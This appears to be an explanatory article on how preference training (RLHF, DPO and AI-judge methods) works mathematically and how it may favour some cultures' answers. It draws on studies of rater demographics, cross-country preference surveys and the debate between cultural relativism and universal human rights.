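# Cultural fairness and multimodal alignment in models trained on human preferences

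## How preference training works

In preference training, a developer shows a rater two or more answers to the same question, records which one the rater prefers, and adjusts a language model so that answers like the preferred one become more likely. The rater may be a paid worker or another AI model. Nearly every chat assistant goes through some version of this, usually near the end of its training.

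Raters judge answers by their own manners, values and knowledge, so a model tuned on their choices may favour one culture's answers even when the user comes from another. A second problem arises when models take in images, speech or video, or produce images, because the better answer then depends on more than the text. *RLHF*, a survey by Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025), named culture and multimodality together as gaps in earlier surveys. Both problems arise from the same training process, which a single prompt can illustrate. Suppose someone types, without naming a country, "A colleague has invited me to dinner at her home. What should I bring?" A bottle of wine would suit many homes but be awkward in a household that does not drink.

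### From web text to candidate answers

The developer first pretrains a large network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it might follow the dinner prompt with advice or with more etiquette questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, produced a list of further requests for stories. Still, a base model already assigns some probability to every possible reply about the dinner, and those probabilities depend on what its training text contained about dinner guests.

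The same paper introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Its models are long obsolete, but it remains a clear public account of the full sequence, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After pretraining, the developer trains the model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers to some 13,000 prompts. For the dinner question, a contractor would write a sensible reply, and training would raise the probability of that reply, token by token. After this step, the model answers questions, and it can answer the same question in many different ways.

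To collect comparisons, OpenAI next sampled between four and nine answers to a prompt and had a contractor rank them. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts yielded many more comparisons. Developers use comparisons partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The rater can only choose among the candidate answers. For example, a rater might pick an answer that recommends wine over one that recommends sweets.

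### Turning choices into a score

The developer wants to improve answers that no rater will ever see, and for that needs a score that extends beyond the recorded choices. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, and r(a) and r(b) are their scores, or rewards. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by three points wins about 95%.

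The formula uses only the gap between two answers' rewards, so a reward has no meaning on its own. Adding ten points to every answer to the dinner question would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The formula also has no term for who is choosing, so a 73–27 split produces a one-point gap whether individual raters are undecided or two groups hold firm, opposing preferences.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing its final layer, the one that produces next-token probabilities, and having it output a single number. Training runs through the recorded pairs and adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, averaged over all of them:

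−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss for a pair is about 0.05 if the network scores the winner three points above the loser, and about 3.05 if it scores the loser three points higher, which leads to a much larger correction. The finished reward model can score any answer to any prompt, but it makes mistakes. In a test that divided the InstructGPT contractors into groups, reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by contractors in the groups they were trained on.

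### The objective and its optimum

In the last stage, policy optimisation, the language model (the "policy" in reinforcement-learning terms) answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The reward model replaced the human raters in this step, and no human looked at the answers.

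Pursuing the score alone would go wrong. The reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it was trained on, and an optimiser with a free hand will drift away from them, towards text that scores well and reads badly. It may also collapse onto one high-scoring answer and lose all variety. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for straying:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

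In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer the model produces, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer. The reference model, p₀, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the output of supervised fine-tuning. E is the average over prompts and the answers that p generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p₀) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as p gives more probability to answers that p₀ makes unlikely. The positive number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

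This objective has an exact solution, and a short derivation reaches it. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Since KL is itself an average over p's answers, the whole objective is a single average:

E[r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y))]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

E[log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − r(y)/β] = E[log(p(y) / (p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))]

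The product p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is never negative, but it does not sum to one over all possible answers. Call its sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution:

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of q, the quantity to minimise is KL(p ‖ q) − log Z. Z does not depend on p, so only the divergence matters, which is never negative and is zero only when p and q are identical. The best p is therefore q, which is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to one.

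The result is easiest to read as odds between two answers:

q(a)/q(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the raters' odds of choosing a over b. The tuned model's odds therefore equal the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, times the reference model's odds. In the dinner example, if the reference model is equally likely to recommend wine and sweets, and 73% of raters prefer the wine, the optimal model with β = 1 recommends wine in 73% of the cases where it recommends either. With β = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with β = 0.1 the odds of wine over sweets are about 22,000 to one. These settings are within the range that Rafailov and colleagues tried in one experiment, 0.05 to 5. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, so the last figure is not a forecast, but a small β does push a majority preference towards a uniform answer.

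The other factor, p₀, matters just as much. An answer that the reference model almost never gives needs a very large reward to become common, and one with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever raters think of it. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning therefore still affect the final model even if preference training works perfectly.

Preference training worked well enough to change how the industry builds models. OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 model 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3's. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second).

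### Skipping the reward model

RLHF in this form is cumbersome, because the developer has to train a separate reward model and then keep generating and scoring answers throughout the final stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, gets to the same optimum by running the solution backwards. If the best model is p₀ · exp(r/β)/Z, then the reward that would make a given model p optimal is r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

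P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − β log(p(b)/p₀(b)))

Everything on the right side of the formula is a probability that the language model or its frozen reference can compute. The developer adjusts p directly to make the formula fit the recorded choices as well as possible. This raises the probability of winners relative to losers and makes the largest corrections where the current ordering is most wrong. The reward is now implicit in how far the model has moved from its reference.

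The two methods are equivalent only at the optimum, and only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices. Finite data and imperfect training can still lead them to different results. In the original tests, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did somewhat better than PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, a GPT-4 judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

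One of the many later variants is SimPO, which drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so the closed-form solution above does not apply to it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares SimPO with PPO and DPO. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that people now use "RLHF" loosely for several overlapping approaches, though strictly it is one member of a wider family that includes DPO. "Preference training" covers the whole family.

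### AI judges and written rules

The mathematics does not require a human rater. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used a model instead of people to compare answers for harmlessness. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then produced two answers to each of a set of provocative prompts. A judge model received the prompt, both answers and a written principle, and answered a multiple-choice question about which answer was better according to that principle. Its choices became the comparison data for harmlessness, while human choices still supplied the data for helpfulness. Anthropic trained a single reward model on both.

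With this method, people influence the model through about ten principles instead of tens of thousands of individual choices. The researchers admitted choosing the principles "in a fairly ad hoc" way. They thought a larger set of stakeholders should later redevelop them, and that the principles should vary with where a developer deploys the model. Outsiders can read and dispute a short list of rules, which they can't do with thousands of individual choices. But a rule such as "choose the less offensive answer" leaves the judge, a language model with its own training history, to decide what counts as offensive. To see whether models could judge answers well, Bai and colleagues tested them on 438 comparisons, and the larger models came close to the performance of reward models trained on human choices. Anthropic's researchers had written those comparisons, so the test measured agreement with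 those researchers.

The practice has since become routine. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude itself uses the document to build many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. The new constitution explains values and reasons at length, replacing an earlier list of separate principles. Anthropic still engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which does not give the share of comparisons they provide.

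OpenAI has a comparable rulebook, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target that the company trains towards and evaluates against, but does not include the training recipe. It argues that written rules remain necessary as models improve because greater intelligence does not settle which trade-offs between values to make. People still have to make those trade-offs, either by writing rules or by choosing between answers.

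### One score for everyone

The reward r(x, y) depends on a prompt and an answer, with no term for the person asking. If someone in Lyon and someone in Lahore type the same question about dinner, their answers come from the same distribution, and the raters' choices that shaped it may have come from neither place. Users can add their country to the prompt, but that helps only if the model has learned what suits the country and raters rewarded answers that took it into account.

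Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values at large. They also found that people who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is evidence against narrow overfitting to 40 individuals, but only weak evidence about culture, because the new raters came from the same vendors and mostly judged prompts in English.

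Preference training can tilt a model towards one culture, but only under certain conditions. The raters, or the rules given to an AI judge, would have to favour that culture's answers. The candidate answers would have to differ enough for this preference to show, and the reward model would have to learn it. Optimisation would then have to move the language model further in that direction than pretraining and fine-tuning already had. Any of these steps could fail, and a model might be culturally narrow for reasons that have little to do with its raters. Research needs to establish how far using a score learned from some people's choices to shape everyone's answers puts other people at a disadvantage.

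## What cultural fairness can mean

A model can put people at a disadvantage in several different ways, and researchers who write about cultural fairness often have only one of them in mind. Most of the work appeals to one of four standards:

- Equal quality: people get equally good help whatever culture they come from and whatever dialect they write in.
- Representing opinion: where people disagree, the model's answers reflect the spread of opinion in a population.
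- Following local norms: the model can adapt to the customs of a place or community when those customs apply.
- Freedom from stereotyping: the model doesn't assume that a person thinks or behaves in some way because of the group they seem to belong to.

For the dinner question, equal quality requires advice that works as well in Lahore as in Lyon, which will often mean different advice for each city. If 70% of people in a country would bring wine, a model that represents their opinion would suggest wine about 70% of the time, or describe the split. A model that follows local norms would stop suggesting wine if it learned that the host's household doesn't drink. A model that avoids stereotyping would not infer this from the host's name.

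Each standard has a weakness. A developer could achieve equal quality by making answers worse for the people who now get the best ones, so the quality of the answers matters as well as the gap between groups. To represent opinion, somebody has to choose a population, and the spread of opinion will differ between a city, a country and a religion. Most of the difficulty in following local norms is working out which ones apply. And a model can avoid stereotypes by never being specific. In focus groups for *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities discussed AI-generated stories meant to reflect their cultures. They complained about stereotyping, but also that some stories contained hardly any cultural detail, even though nothing in them was obviously wrong.

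*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) sorts existing tests in a similar way, by whether they treat culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics (how people act in particular situations) or bias. The last three correspond roughly to opinion, norms and stereotyping. Equal quality has no counterpart because it compares groups, which a researcher could do with any of these tests. Knowledge does not correspond to a kind of fairness, since a model can know a lot about a culture and still treat its members badly.

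### Knowing a culture and acting on it

Researchers in this field have no agreed definition of culture. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 300 papers and takes its definition from the anthropologist Leslie White, who located culture in people's beliefs and practices, their dealings with one another, and the objects they make. The survey defines cultural awareness as the ability to recognise the social context of a task and interpret the task accordingly. Context matters for deciding what counts as hate speech, for example, but not for arithmetic. This definition includes what others call cultural alignment, meaning agreement between the views a model expresses and those of a group. But awareness and alignment are worth distinguishing, because a model can explain why a community disapproves of divorce without expressing disapproval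 itself.

In practice, each dataset has its own definition, as Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Culture Funnel*. When they asked people to label the cultural content of training texts in six languages, agreement was weak, between 0.24 and 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same people mostly agreed well about geographical content. Apparently, people can tell that a text concerns Korea much more easily than they can say whether, or how, it concerns Korean culture.

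Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, used 9,261 everyday scenarios from 75 countries to test whether models that know a custom also follow it in their advice. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the documented custom is to open it later. When the prompt named the country, three models picked the customary option from a pair 76–87% of the time, but only 58–75% of their free-form advice fitted the custom. The researchers conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models behave. Lucky guesses explain part of the gap, though. A model that knew the custom in half the cases and guessed at random in the rest would score 75% on a two-way choice, and correcting for such guesses removes most or all of the gap for each of the three models.

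In a more convincing experiment, the researchers added a false statement of the custom to each prompt, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of advice from the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, that fit the real custom fell to 18%. When they blocked the model's internal access to the false statement while it answered, the share rose to 58%, almost the same as when the prompt mentioned no custom. So the model still had the knowledge but followed the prompt instead. The largest of the three models, with 27 billion parameters, was less affected by false statements, so the weakness may be smaller in the much larger models that most people use.

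### When the standards disagree

Suppose a man tells a model that his mother has just died and that he keeps wondering where she is now. A reply about her soul and prayer might comfort him if he is a believer and grate on him if he isn't. A reply about how grief usually unfolds might do the reverse. The model knows nothing else about him except that 90% of people in his country believe in an afterlife.

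A model that follows the majority's norm gives everyone the spiritual reply, which suits 90% of such users. A model that represents opinion gives that reply nine times out of ten, at random. This suits only 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because some believers get the secular reply and most non-believers still get the spiritual one. Reflecting the spread of opinion makes sense when someone asks what people in a country think, but it makes little sense when consoling one person. However, the majority rule fails on equal quality, because the same 10% of users get the unsuitable reply every time. It also relies on the sort of assumption that freedom from stereotyping forbids.

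A model can avoid this problem by responding to the man rather than to his country, either by taking up his own words or by gently asking what he believes. Models may not do this reliably. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined cases in which a cultural norm conflicted with a personal preference. In a set of illustrative examples, models favored the preference mainly when the stakes were low or the scenario stressed comfort or autonomy, and favored the norm when it involved respect, family obligation or ritual, all of which are involved in a death in the family. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which trains models to generate cultural norms as guidance for advice, recommends presenting these norms as expectations of limited scope that a user can contest or decline.

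A system that assigns each user one culture will get some of a migrant's questions wrong, however much it knows about each culture, because norms attach to situations as well as to people. Suppose a woman grew up in Turkey, lives in Germany and writes to the model in English. If she asks how to turn down her manager's invitation, German office manners probably matter most. If she asks what to say to her aunt after a funeral, Turkish manners do, unless the aunt has also spent forty years in Germany. The model may not be able to infer anything about her culture from her English. She may also have left Turkey partly to get away from its customs, and a model that kept recommending them would be both following a norm and stereotyping her.

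### Country, language and religion as stand-ins

Datasets need labels, so researchers use something easy to record as a proxy for culture. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that most projects use nationality, ethnicity, language or survey values without justifying the choice, and so reduce cultures to static stereotypes. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a test may look cross-cultural while covering only a narrow part of culture, such as local trivia or national answers to a values questionnaire.

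Country labels carry information. In tests by Arif and colleagues, naming the country raised the share of fitting free-form advice by 15 to 23 percentage points and cut the lead of five English-speaking countries over the rest from 22–26 points to 7–9. For some questions, such as those about law or public holidays, a country is the right unit.

Measuring fairness by country hides differences within each country. The Inglehart–Welzel map of values, for example, gives each country a single point, which averages over people who differ widely. *Toward Cultural Alignment* reports that focus groups of Kikuyu and Luo people in Kenya and amaXhosa people in South Africa found sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories that were supposed to be about their own communities. A check by country would catch that mistake but miss a Luo custom in a Kikuyu story. Errors within a country mostly affect minorities,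 because a national average describes the majority best. Pawar and colleagues note that detailed data is usually missing for under-represented cultures.

Language is an even looser guide to culture. Spanish alone covers some twenty countries, and Sahu and colleagues found that adding languages to a training dataset widened the range of places it mentioned but soon stopped raising its share of cultural content. Yet the language of a prompt can change an answer where it arguably shouldn't. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, in English and translated into seven other languages. Most models endorsed the restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an extreme case and now a very old model, had an average endorsement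 score of 2.8 out of 5 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

This doesn't show that the models were adapting to Chinese or Indian culture. Machine translation may have softened the scenarios, or the models may have had less safety training in those languages. Whatever the cause, a model could give a Hindi speaker in Toronto a different view of a curfew than it gives her English-speaking neighbour, though both live under the same government.

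Naming a user's religion can also affect a chatbot's answers differently from naming their country, even when researchers choose both to suggest the same attitudes. Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, sent hostile statements about gay people to ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard and collected 800 replies. Some prompts began "I live in Russia" or "I live in Saudi Arabia", and others "I am an Orthodox Christian" or "I am a Conservative Muslim". With no background given, 54% of the words in Bard's replies expressed explicit support for gay people. That share barely changed when the prompt named a country, but fell to 28% when it named a religion. ChatGPT's share started at 14% and fell in every case. Neither chatbot became openly hostile, and most of the lost support was replaced by neutral explanation. Both systems have since been retired, so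 the figures are only historical, but they show that a chatbot's answers can depend heavily on which stand-in for an attitude the user mentions.

### Local values and universal rights

The speaker in those prompts holds a view, common where he lives, that denies other people equal treatment. A model that follows local norms would go along with this view, but one that aims for equal quality would not, because a gay user in the same country also needs good help, and deferring to the majority would give him worse advice than his neighbours get. Some of the conflict disappears if the model describes a norm without endorsing it. A gay man in a country that criminalises homosexuality badly needs to know the law, and a model that kept quiet about it in the name of equality would endanger him. The remaining question is whether the model should ever adopt the local view as its own, which involves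 a dispute that long predates chatbots.

The classic case for deferring to local values is the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), which Melville Herskovits wrote while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He feared that the declaration would present Western European and American values as universal, as colonial powers had done. He argued that individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures. He also argued that nobody had found a scientific way to rank cultures, and that values are relative to the culture they come from, so a code drawn from one culture applies less well to others. He concluded that a declaration of human rights must include people's right to live by their own traditions.

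The political scientist Jack Donnelly answered this kind of argument in *The Relative Universality of Human Rights* (2007). He replies that the premise about individuals treats culture as something its members have agreed on. People within a culture constantly fight over it, and some of them can coerce the rest, so deferring to "the culture" may mean deferring to whoever won. Herskovits had partly foreseen this problem. He suggested that where a government oppresses people, outsiders could appeal to the deeper values of the culture against it. But that works only if those values condemn the oppression. He also held that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom", which leaves a gay man with no appeal if his society's definition excludes him.

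Donnelly comes close to accepting the premise that no standard stands above all cultures. He doubts that anyone can establish a single objective foundation for human rights, because believers in one doctrine rarely persuade believers in another. But he denies that tolerance follows from this premise. Without such a standard, a culture that despises outsiders is as defensible as one that respects them, and nobody has grounds to object. This seems to be his most damaging objection, because relativists want mutual respect to bind everyone, which is itself a universal rule.

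The premise about origins is not much stronger. An idea can be useful far from where it began, and Donnelly argues that human rights did not grow out of ancient Western culture anyway, since the West ignored or rejected them for most of its history. In his account, they arose as a defence against modern markets and bureaucratic states, which now exist nearly everywhere. He also notes that by May 2006 the six main human rights conventions had an average of 166 member states each. As he partly concedes, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments violate treaties they have signed, and a signature is little evidence of what ordinary citizens believe.

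The legal scholar Makau Mutua, whom Donnelly quotes, sees the human rights movement as the latest stage of a Eurocentric colonial project. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, start from that worry, since they think AI fairness researchers already export Western values without admitting it. They still propose human rights as the basis for aligning AI across cultures. They write that Western states have used rights language for their own ends, but that anti-colonial movements and opponents of authoritarian governments have used it too, and that people from the Global South helped build the institutions behind it. They claim that rights protect the most important things, not that they cover everything in ethics.

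Another political scientist, Michael Goodhart, argues in *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008) that both camps wrongly assume human rights must be universal to be legitimate. He thinks rights are legitimate because they give people a way to resist domination, whether by a state, a husband, a parent or a religious authority. If he is right, a model can legitimately help a woman resist a forced marriage without proof that her whole culture would approve.

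Anthropologists themselves have changed their position. The American Anthropological Association's *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999) takes the Universal Declaration as its baseline and adds collective rights. Its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* reaffirms that position but opposes any jurisdiction imposing its own interpretation of rights on another. Few of these authors now defend either extreme, and the remaining disagreement is over how much the shared minimum includes.

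Donnelly treats broad concepts such as freedom of religion as universal, but lets societies differ over how to interpret them and even more over how to put them into practice. For example, he would probably tolerate a religious ban on leaving Islam, but not the execution of people who leave. His minimum for gay rights is weaker than many readers would expect. He argues that a state violates gay people's rights if it refuses to protect them from violence, but when he wrote, international law did not clearly forbid discrimination against them. Vicsek and colleagues cite him in arguing that culturally adapted AI must rest on human rights. But their prompts also concerned marriage and adoption, where a minimum that depends on worldwide agreement gives a model little basis for supporting equality. A developer who wants a model to support equality on these issues has to defend it on its merits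 and accept that many societies disagree.

OpenAI has had to draw such a line in practice, because it offers governments local versions of ChatGPT. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the company says that localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts", and that it will not allow uses such as persecution or mass surveillance anywhere. The localisation rule is clearest for facts and gives less guidance on consoling the bereaved or advising a dinner guest, where people disagree about values and manners. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also makes an exception for local law, and laws are one of the main ways societies deny groups equal treatment. Where a law forces it to remove something, OpenAI promises to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

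It is also not always clear whose values a local version would reflect. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* relays a report by the news outlet Semafor that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would use the local Arabic dialect. One source said that the state also wanted the chatbot to project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Using the dialect would serve equal quality, but the political line, if the source is right, would be a government's preference. Donnelly's rule of thumb for such cases is that the more coercion a departure from shared norms involves, the less outsiders should tolerate it.

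## Who compares the answers, and what they are offered

The argument that preference training narrows a model's judgments starts with three claims about the comparison data. The first is that raters come from few places. The second is that people from different cultures prefer different answers, so the raters' choices favour their own cultures. The third is that raters never see some of the answers they might have liked best. The remaining steps are about how the developer combines the choices into one score and how far training on that score moves the model.

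There is good evidence that raters see too narrow a range of answers. The evidence on where raters come from and how much tastes differ between countries is not strong enough to support the argument.

### Where the raters come from

OpenAI hired its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It sent them an anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with the rest from seven other countries. Three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The respondents came from few countries, and most were not Western. If raters simply passed on the manners of their own countries, InstructGPT should have reflected those of the Philippines and Bangladesh more than those of the United States.

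About 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI chose contractors partly by how often their judgments matched those of its own researchers, aiming for at least 75% agreement. Hiring this way favours people who share the developer's taste, wherever they live.

Some datasets rely on even fewer people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 28 raters made most of the comparisons in HH, an open dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. These researchers, most of them at Meta, struggled to recruit raters in five countries who were representative of generative AI users there. Raters over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call, 69% of the Indian raters were men, and graduates were heavily over-represented. All raters also had to know some English so that the staff checking the quality of their work could read their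 explanations.

Outsiders know little about who does this work for the large laboratories today. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored major developers on 100 indicators since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked, among other things, whether companies disclose where their main groups of data workers live and what instructions those workers receive. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the mix of companies changed and the team made several indicators stricter, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But even in 2024, when the average was higher, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers remained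 opaque, though several companies reported for that edition that they used no human labour to create training data.

AI judges may favor some tastes over others. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) recorded the internal activations of small open models as they processed answers that people had preferred or rejected. On widely used preference datasets, fine-tuning and preference training moved the activations for the two kinds of answer up to 40% further apart. On ratings from people in many countries, the gap shrank or disappeared. They infer that aligned models make poor judges for people outside the mainstream.

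This evidence is indirect. Their main example is a model with one billion parameters. When they asked a model of that size outright to pick the better answer, it did no better than chance, even on the standard datasets. A model with 14 billion parameters was right 90% of the time on one of those datasets, so the result may not carry over to the much larger models that companies can use as judges.

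### How far tastes differ between countries

The ratings from many countries in that experiment come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024). In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific. Each person completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave, and then held about six conversations with models. Two could be about anything, two were about something that reflected the person's values, and two were about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made an answer good, and continued with the model they had rated highest. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, reuses these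 data because few other datasets link ratings to detailed profiles of the raters.

People's preferences among models varied somewhat with where they lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. However, random samples of 100 participants also disagreed a good deal about which of the top ten models was best, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. A model's rank also reflects much besides culture. For example, longer answers scored higher and refusals lower, although such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

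The clearest results concern differences within one country. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of Americans whose favourite model everybody then has to use. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better but left non-white people worse off. No choice suited everyone, and even the most popular model in the US came first only 45% of the time when it was shown with three other models picked at random (chance would give 25%).

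PRISM probably understates how much cultures differ. All its participants spoke English and did paid tasks online, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these problems in a separate survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Participants answered in their national languages, except in India, where half used English.

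The survey had 60 prompts of the sort that people type into chatbots every day, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and each participant saw 20 of them. Every prompt came with four short answers. Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B had written one of them with no special guidance. The researchers had picked the other three by hand so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. For 70% of the prompts, the values came from the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, which summarise how countries differ in the World Values Survey:

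- Traditional values stress religion, family ties and deference to authority. Secular-rational values stress reason and individual autonomy, and give more room to social change.
- Survival values stress economic and physical security. Self-expression values stress tolerance, equality and a say in decisions.

A person who always chose the secular-rational answer scored 1 on the first dimension, one who always chose the traditional answer scored 0, and the balanced answer counted as 0.5. The second dimension worked the same way. In every country most people scored near the middle, with sizeable groups in all four corners. The five countries looked much alike, even though researchers had derived these two dimensions because they separate countries.

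If Indians and Americans choose similarly, replacing American raters with Indian ones would change little, which is a serious objection to the claim that raters' choices favour their own cultures. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their everyday prompts explain the similarity. The World Values Survey questions behind the dimensions are about God, abortion, national pride and the like, on which countries differ more than they do on everyday questions such as how to stop procrastinating. The survey also tested broad values rather than local manners, so it has little bearing on questions such as what to bring to a dinner in Lahore.

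The scores are also noisy. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose the unguided Llama answer, because that answer usually duplicated the secular-rational or self-expression option. Americans chose it 61% of the time, so an American who saw 14 prompts on the two dimensions would have only five or six choices left across both. With so few choices behind each score, part of the spread between individuals must be noise, and a person who clicked at random would tend to score near the middle, whatever their country.

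The analysis leaves out cases where people picked the unguided answer, which Italians did 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. This is the largest difference between countries in the study, and it suggests that a model's default output suits Americans best. Careless answering could explain some of the gap, since it would pull any country's rate towards 25%. The defaults are hardly unpopular, though, since people in every country picked the unguided answer more often than chance would predict.

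Tastes vary, but on everyday questions a person's country predicts them poorly. The argument about narrowing still holds if it is about differences between people instead of countries. If raters all preferred secular answers, religious users would be badly served in Ohio as well as in Uttar Pradesh.

### Four versions of the same answer

To measure how much candidate answers differ, Zhang and colleagues gave the survey's prompts to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama from early 2025 or earlier. Each model answered every prompt 20 times. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer from the survey. Its judgments were correct 80–91% of the time on the hand-labelled answers.

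In English, almost all the models leaned toward both secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of human scores were at least that high on both. This is the share of people whose preferences fall in the region the models occupy, not how often a model gives people an answer they like. The researchers calculated it from the scores that exclude the popular Llama answer, so it probably exaggerates the mismatch.

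The models' answers were a little less uniform in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Asked in English to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model praised the site's inclusivity and value for civic engagement. In Hindi it emphasised that Wikipedia is free and saves time. Most open comparison data, though, is in English, the language in which the models' answers varied least.

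A rater usually sees no more than four answers, which developers normally generate independently by running one or more models repeatedly with some randomness. Only 15% of sets of four made this way contained an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. More randomness did not reliably raise these shares, because it varies the wording more than the values.

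Generating more answers per prompt would help only slowly. If each answer has the same small chance p of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. If that probability is 15%, p is about 4%, and a set would need 23 answers to reach 60%. The real number would be higher, since some prompts hardly ever produce a traditional answer.

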